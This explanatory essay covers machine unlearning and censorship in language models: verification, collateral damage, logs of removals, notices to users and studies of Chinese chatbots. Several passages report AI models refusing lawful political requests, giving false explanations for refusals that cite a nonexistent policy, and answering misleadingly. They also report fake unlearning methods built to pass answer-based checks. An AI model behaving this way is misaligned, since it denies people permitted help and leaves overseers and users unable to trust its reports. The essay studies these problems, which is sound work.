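A developer could pass all these tests without removing anything. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built two fake removal methods for models that classify images. One changed only the last layer, which turns the model's internal calculations into an answer. The other recognised the pictures on the removal list and returned the kind of answer a model gives for pictures it has never seen. Checks based only on the models' answers accepted the fakes about 97 percent of the time.

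Zhou and colleagues then designed a check that compares the internal calculations of the old and new models, both on the forgotten pictures and on similar pictures that the model should still remember. If the calculations have changed substantially only for the forgotten pictures, that is evidence of real unlearning. The check rejected more than 99 percent of the fakes and was right 98.9 percent of the time in one group of tests and 94.9 percent in another. It relies on the developer handing over the model it really uses, and nobody has shown that it works on a large chatbot.

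Such a check also requires the old model. A developer that has promised to remove someone's data could seal the old weights until an auditor has made the comparison, and then delete them unless somebody else has a good reason to keep them. The auditor should be independent, because the developer saves money if the check is lenient.

A model that no longer gives out the information may still show signs of having had it. One method that Savelli and colleagues tested trained the model to say that it didn't know about the forgotten actors. A retrained model would usually have guessed, so the refusal was a clue that the model had once had the information. They also ran a statistical test that estimates whether a model was trained on a particular text. After this method, the test scored 0.87 on whole people, compared with 0.51 for a retrained model and about 0.5 for guessing.

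This makes it hard to prove to people that their data have been deleted. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) proposes judging methods on how much the model forgets, how much it keeps, whether it reveals what it trained on, and whether users get evidence that their data are gone. None of the eleven methods it covers did well on all four. A signal that proves deletion to the woman on the forum might also show a stranger that the model had trained on her posts. The paper proposes letting an auditor see the signal inside the model while keeping it out of the model's public answers.

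### Damage to related knowledge

Unlearning can also remove things that nobody asked a model to forget. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, made 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, covering ten topics, and applied three methods to two models. On average, performance fell even on passages about unrelated topics, though by less than on other passages about the forget set's topic, and it fell most on the forget set itself.

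One model was also tested with multiple-choice questions after the harshest method was applied. Its accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set (from 61.4 to 52.1 percent), 3.6 points on the same topic and 2.9 points on other topics. This is a poor trade-off, because the model lost some of its other knowledge and still answered more than half of the forget-set questions correctly. Gentler methods did less damage but also removed less.

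Facts that closely resemble the forgotten ones are most at risk. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) shows this mathematically for two simple kinds of model, using a retrained model as the reference. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds the same pattern in language models, and gives the nearest facts extra weight when training the model to keep the rest of its knowledge. The woman on the forum wanted the model to keep what it had learned about her illness from other members, which is the knowledge most like her posts. A general exam would probably miss any loss of that knowledge, so the developer should ask the model questions about the illness before and after the removal.

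Developers may be able to spot a risky removal in advance. Su and colleagues trained a program to predict a removal's damage by analyzing the texts, mainly how similar the forget set was to the other material. In one setting, its predictions accounted for about 82 percent of the variation in damage on topics it hadn't seen. If the predicted damage is high, the developer could choose a smaller forget set, or block the outputs and wait for the next training run.

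It may also help to train a model to keep subjects separate. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) describes six small models, trained on Wikipedia, that kept biology separate from other knowledge to different degrees. For the same amount of forgetting, the models that separated it most lost about four times less of their other knowledge under two unlearning methods, and 1.3 times less under a third. The developer has to choose the subject before training, so this approach would suit virology better than an individual's forum posts.

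### Copies that nobody can recall

All these methods work on a model the developer still controls. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can save the file, run it offline and pass it on. The developer doesn't know who has copies and can't switch them off. Releasing a corrected version doesn't change the old copies, and other people may already have built new models from them.

Aslam and colleagues note that earlier versions of Stable Diffusion kept circulating through unofficial channels after Stability AI retrained the model. People could still use them to make explicit images and imitate artists' styles. They therefore ask whether the company should have released version 1.5 at all.

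A developer can still take down the official download and ask websites to remove their copies. This may be worth doing for someone whose address the model reveals, because it makes the model harder to find, but the developer should tell that person that copies remain. The best time to act is before release, so a developer that plans to publish weights should first deal with every forgetting request it has received and test the model more strictly than one it keeps on its own servers.

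### Matching the method to the reason

The table below is a proposal based on this evidence. It gives the weakest method that would satisfy each reason for removal, but a law or court order may require more.

| Reason for forgetting | Minimum method | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A user deletes a chat or memory that no model has trained on | Delete it from the store and rebuild any summary that used it | Search the store, then ask the chatbot |
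| The chatbot makes a false claim about someone | Give it a reliable source, and block the claim if that fails | Ask in several wordings and languages, and ask about people with the same name |
| A private person objects to the use of her posts | Block the information now, exclude the posts and their copies from the next training run, and set a date for withdrawing the old model | Search the new training data for copies, and test related knowledge |
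| The weights hold very sensitive data and the next training run is far off | Unlearn the data as a temporary measure, and keep the block | An independent auditor compares the old and new models |
| The model recites a copyrighted book | Block the recitation, and exclude the book from future training unless the owner licenses it | Measure how much of the text the model can complete, and check that it can still discuss the book |
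| The developer had no right to the data, and the model depends on them | Retrain without the data or delete the model, after sealing any evidence | A regulator inspects the new training files |
| Dangerous knowledge in a model with private weights | Restrict it to approved users | Skilled testers keep trying to get past the restriction |
| Dangerous knowledge in a model whose weights the developer will publish | Exclude it before training | Before release, test whether further training brings the knowledge back |
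| Someone wants to remove information that may be evidence | Seal a complete copy first, then block the information in the working system | An outsider confirms that the copy is complete and usable |

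## Recording, publishing and reviewing decisions

Suppose a developer removes some files from its training data and confirms through testing that the next model lacks the information in them. Five years later, a researcher notices that the company's chatbots can't answer questions about the subject. Unless the developer recorded what it did, she can't tell whether somebody removed the information or it was never in the training data.

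Archivists have the same problem with paper records. A historian who finds a gap in a ministry's files will draw different conclusions depending on whether officials shredded the papers under a routine rule, somebody lost them, or nobody ever wrote them. When an MP asked which minister had approved the destruction of the Windrush landing cards, the government did not name anyone.

### Destruction certificates

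A retention schedule gives the reason an office may destroy a kind of record, and a *destruction certificate* is the evidence that someone destroyed such records on a particular day, with permission.

Suppose a council wants to destroy forty boxes of old requests for housing repairs. A records manager lists the boxes, finds the line of the retention schedule that covers them and checks that no legal hold applies. The head of the housing office signs the list to approve it. Whoever shreds the papers then records the date and method and signs too, often with a witness.

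Many archives keep these certificates permanently. They take up little space, because one line can cover a whole box, and they protect the office as well as the historian. If a tenant sues and the council can't produce her letter, the certificate helps show that the council didn't destroy the letter to win the case.

A decision can be certified and still be bad. Queensland's archivist approved the destruction of the Heiner documents within a day. But the letters and cabinet papers about the decision survived, so a later inquiry could work out who had known what.

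### What a log of forgetting should contain

A developer could keep a similar log of everything it removes or blocks. Unlike a destruction certificate, the log would need a test result, because a developer can't be as sure as a council that the information is gone, and a date for reviewing the decision, because developers can reverse some kinds of forgetting.

The table shows two invented entries, one for the woman on the patients' forum and one for a ministry that orders a chatbot to stop discussing cracks in a dam.

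| Question | Her forum posts | The ministry's order |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developer remove? | 212 items from one website, listed by code number | Answers about the safety of one named dam |
| Who asked? | The person who wrote them | The ministry, which cited a security law |
| Who decided? | A reviewer, under the rule for private people's posts | The company's lawyers, who objected in writing |
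| For what reason? | She objected to the use of sensitive information | The ministry said that the reports could help an attacker |
| By what method? | Block the information now, exclude the posts from the next training run, then withdraw the old model | Block answers inside that country |
| What did the tests find? | No leaks in three languages, but traces may remain in the old model | The chatbot declines there and answers elsewhere |
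| When will someone review it? | On the day the old model is due for withdrawal | In six months, when the block ends unless the ministry renews it |
| Who can read the entry? | The regulator | Everyone |

The review date matters because temporary fixes tend to last. Hine, Novelli and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Trustworthy AI Through Machine Unlearning*, recall that Google Photos labelled two Black people as gorillas in 2015. Google responded by stopping people from searching their photos for gorillas, and Apple did the same. In 2023 *The New York Times* reported that neither app could find a gorilla. The mislabelling happened because the training data contained too few pictures of Black people, and blocking a search term could not fix that.

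The developer should also be unable to rewrite the log. It could give a regulator a copy every month, or publish a hash of the log, so that anyone could detect a change to an old entry.

### Recording a removal without repeating it

A careless log would list everything that people most wanted forgotten, and leaving out the secret itself isn't always enough to protect it. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that must forget that Acme Corp plans to buy BetaAI for $850 million. Another document gives Acme's largest investment of the year as about $850 million. The paper deals with what the model can still infer, but readers of a log can make the same kind of inference. If the entry read "Acme's planned purchase of BetaAI", anyone who had seen the other document could guess the price.

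Codes can also reveal the information they stand for. A hash is a safe way to identify a whole book, but not a date of birth, because a century has only about 36,500 possible dates. A laptop could hash them all in less than a second and find the match.

A better entry would give the source and the kind of information, and refer to items by random numbers, with the key kept in a sealed file. Before publishing an entry, the developer could give it to someone with a search engine and ask them to work out what information had been removed. If they succeed, the entry is too detailed.

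Even a well-written entry can expose a private person if it is the only one of its kind that week, so the developer should publish only totals for private people's requests, such as how many requests about health it received in three months and how many it granted. Governments, companies and politicians acting in their public roles have a much weaker claim to secrecy, so the developer should normally publish their requests individually.

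### Telling users that something is missing

Whether a chatbot should tell users that it is withholding something depends mostly on who wanted it withheld.

If a chatbot says it is withholding information about a private person, the notice can cause the harm that withholding was supposed to prevent. A stranger who is told that the chatbot can't share a woman's health information learns that it has some. When users in Europe search for most people's names, Google deals with this problem by showing a notice that it may have removed results, whether or not it has delisted anything. A chatbot could include a similar notice in all its answers about private people.

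When a government is responsible for a block, developers should give users the details. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) recommends that developers tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer, and name the country and the restriction. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, also wants AI companies to publish how they respond to governments' requests.

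The notice should come from the developer's records, because a model's own explanation may be false. In the Board's tests, models sometimes refused to write a flyer against Xi Jinping or Saudi Arabia's crown prince, with the explanation that they had a general policy against criticising named leaders. The same models then wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles, and as far as the Board could tell, no such policy existed.

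A user who gets an open refusal at least knows to look elsewhere, while one who gets a confident false answer has little reason to check it. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes tests of three Chinese chatbots in which DeepSeek refused most often, but clearly. Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen gave longer answers, some of them completely misleading.

Notices don't work well for information that a developer left out of training, because the chatbot has no list of what it never learned. Users have to rely on the developer's published list of excluded categories.

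### Telling other companies

Under the GDPR, an organisation that erases someone's personal data must also tell everyone it passed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A developer that shared its training files would have to send the recipients a list of what to delete. The list should identify the data by web address or code, because including the text itself would spread the information further.

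Companies that build products on a model need a different kind of notice. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that people have downloaded Qwen more than 3 billion times, and that Airbnb and Uber are among the American companies that use it. Their customers could run into omissions that neither company chose. The Oversight Board wants developers to describe their restrictions in model cards, the documents that many developers publish with a model. A developer can't notify everyone who has downloaded a model's weights, so it should describe later changes on the download page too.

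### Political censorship in Chinese models

Government censorship is probably the most important thing a log should expose. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that could harm national unity or social stability. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before they launch.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five others, generally in 100 separate conversations each. They took the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages blocked in China. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, compared with at most 2.8 percent for the others. The gap was much smaller on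 30 less sensitive topics, so differences in model quality probably don't fully explain it.

Some answers were worse than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison in China, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu tested models from 2023 and 2025, and they caution that their study doesn't prove that regulation caused these differences.

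Most of the censorship in Chinese chatbots seems to be suppression. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) sent 80 sensitive questions, each in three languages or scripts, to five Chinese chatbots in March 2025 and intercepted the data that came back. They found filters outside the models that acted on users' questions, search results and answers. In some cases a nearly complete answer reached the user's computer, but the website didn't display it.

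Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models with a neater design. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the word for the government.

| Models | Refused when set in China | Refused when set in a foreign democracy | Refused when set in an invented place |
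|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Nothing else in the request changed, so a model's general caution can't explain the difference. The Chinese models also refused more than half of the requests to organise people in *support* of the government. This fits earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that officials worry more about people organising than about criticism.

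Counting refusals can miss many answers that avoid the question or endorse official positions. When Liu and colleagues questioned Chinese models in Chinese, 23 percent of the answers avoided the question without refusing, compared with 2 percent in English. Ozerov (2026) reports in *How pro-China are Chinese models?* that, apart from DeepSeek's latest model, recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse official positions instead. They don't always do so, though. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

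The effects also reach questions about other countries. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, Kimi switched to official Chinese messaging in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek did so in about a quarter.

### The objection that every developer draws lines

A defender of the Chinese companies could answer that every developer decides what its models won't discuss. American companies' models refuse to help with viruses and are cautious about politics too. The Oversight Board asked ten models, most of them American, to write flyers and poems criticising leaders and governments. On average, the models refused 34 percent of the requests about countries that restrict speech and 14 percent of those about freer countries, even though the Board sent the requests from Australia. The American models in Liu and colleagues'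 experiment also refused far more often when the request concerned China.

The objection is right that refusing isn't wrong in itself, and that American companies need to explain themselves. But it matters whether a rule protects the public or whoever made it. A chatbot's refusal to help make a virus benefits people who might die in an epidemic, while its refusal to help organise a lawful petition mainly benefits the government that would have received it.

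It also matters whether a developer may publish the rule and whether anyone can challenge it. A developer under secret orders can't keep an honest public log, so public logs would fail in the countries where people need them most. Outsiders then have to test the models themselves, and paired requests like those of Liu and colleagues are a good way to do so.

### Whose information disappears

Some people who need an AI system to forget something are less likely than others to request it. To make a request, a person has to know that the right exists, find the form, and explain her case in a language the company understands. A businessman with a lawyer will find this much easier than a refugee. A developer could check for this problem by recording, with the person's consent, the country each request came from, the language it was written in, and whether a paid representative sent it.

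Removals also affect some groups more than others. If a model's training data include 200,000 pages about a large city and 400 about a small ethnic minority, and the developer removes 40 pages from each, the city loses 0.02 percent of its pages and the minority loses 10 percent. The National Archives takes this into account when it appraises personal files. Records about a small number of people may deserve permanent preservation if they cover a large share of an ethnic group or of a region's residents.

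Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Undone*, argue that forgetting can protect people or silence them. Deleting biased data may reduce harm, but forgetting the views of underrepresented groups may lead others to ignore what those groups know. They also count exclusion as forgetting, because somebody decides which people and events are worth collecting. The paper is a short outline of a talk, with no measurements and no test for telling protective forgetting from silencing.

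A developer should ask whose words a chatbot is being asked to forget and who would benefit. If a woman asks it to forget her own posts on a patients' forum about a drug's side effects, forgetting them protects her, but doing so at the request of the drug's manufacturer would silence her.

Belonging to a small minority shouldn't weaken a person's right to be forgotten, so if a member asks the developer to remove her own posts, it should judge her request like anyone else's. The developer can make up for the loss by asking the community what else they would like the model to learn. It has more freedom over its own filters, so it should take the most care there with groups that have few pages in the training data.

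### Losses that nobody chose

Some information disappears without any request. Pan and Xu point out that censors have deleted so much from the Chinese internet that accounts of protests are largely missing from the text developers collect there. Even if a company trained a model on all of that text, unfiltered, those accounts would still be largely missing from its training data.

Official material can fill gaps in training data. Osmonbekov's *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state media in a public collection of training data. The researchers trained an older Meta model on just 6,400 examples of state-scripted news, and it then gave the more Beijing-friendly answer nearly 80 percent of the time. They also asked American models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Claude Opus was more favourable to China's leaders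 and institutions in Chinese than in English 88.2 percent of the time, and GPT-4o 84 percent. The study doesn't show that Beijing set out to influence these companies.

A developer's own filters can also remove useful text. A program that drops pages with sexual words might also drop health advice for gay teenagers, without anyone seeing the page. The developer should log each filter as a decision, with its rule and the share of documents it removed. Independent sampling could help check these filters, as well as those that target dangerous texts, but it has limits.

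Suppose a filter removes 40 million documents and an auditor reads 300 without finding a mistake. If 1 percent of the removals were mistakes, the chance of such a clean sample would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the true share is probably below 1 percent. That could still mean almost 400,000 mistakes. The sample would also be nearly useless for a small group. If the filter had removed all 500 pages in a rare language, the chance of the auditor seeing even one of them would be about

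300 × 500 / 40,000,000 ≈ 0.004

The developer should compare the share of documents it removed in each language and from each kind of source. A filter that removes 8 percent of English pages but 60 percent of Welsh ones needs review.

### Requests meant to do damage

Hine and colleagues warn that people could misuse unlearning. An attacker could send requests that make a model less fair, for example by having it forget enough examples of one group that the group is underrepresented. A reviewer reading the requests one at a time might find each one reasonable and approve them all. A log showing the totals for each source would make the pattern easier to spot.

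Developers could misuse unlearning too. Hine and colleagues, including Floridi, repeat his worry that it could make companies careless about what they collect. Hine and colleagues recommend assessing beforehand how a removal would affect accuracy and bias, keeping a secure history of each version of the dataset, watching for suspicious patterns, and giving users a channel for requests and appeals.

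They also want developers to guarantee that unlearning has worked. Nobody can yet guarantee this for a large chatbot, so a log entry should list the tests and their results but not certify that the information is gone.

Keeping every old version of a dataset would also keep the woman's posts, so a list of what changed between versions would usually be enough.

### Appeals and objections

Someone whose request is refused should be able to ask for a second reviewer, who examines the request before seeing the first reviewer's conclusion. Under the GDPR, the company must already give the person its reasons for refusing and tell them that they can challenge the refusal.

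Appeals are also an easy way to find bad rules. If reviewers overturn 3 percent of refusals in most categories but 35 percent of those about old criminal accusations, the rule for accusations probably needs rewriting.

People who lose access also need a way to object. A toxicologist who finds that a chatbot no longer answers her questions should be able to look up the block in the public log and explain how it affects her work. This doesn't work for requests from private individuals, because the public can't see them. When the regulator checks a sample of those requests, it could appoint somebody to argue for keeping the information.

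### Reviewing old decisions and restoring information

When compelling evidence leads the National Archives to reappraise records, the Archives involves the agency and the public. Compelling evidence is a demanding standard, and it should be demanding for private people. The woman on the forum shouldn't have to defend her request every year. But if Dorian, the payroll clerk, stood for public office, that would be a good reason to review his case.

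Government orders should have the opposite default and lapse on a fixed date unless the government renews them and gives its reasons, because officials rarely volunteer that a secret no longer matters. Blocks on dangerous knowledge fall between these two cases, and the developer should check regularly whether the knowledge has become common or a narrower filter would be enough.

A developer can easily lift a filter, but can restore a source it excluded from training only in the next training run, and only if someone still has the files.

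When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can sometimes restore what was removed. On 31 October 2026, a company called Interpretic AI released a version of Qwen3.8-27B with the censorship removed, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). As of 1 November, nobody had independently replicated the company's measurements. Ozerov found that some altered versions of Qwen lean less towards official positions, but that the original lean can still reappear in their answers.

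When a developer restores information it had removed, it should add a new entry to the log and leave the old one in place. It should also notify everyone it told about the removal, or other companies will keep deleting information that the developer has restored.
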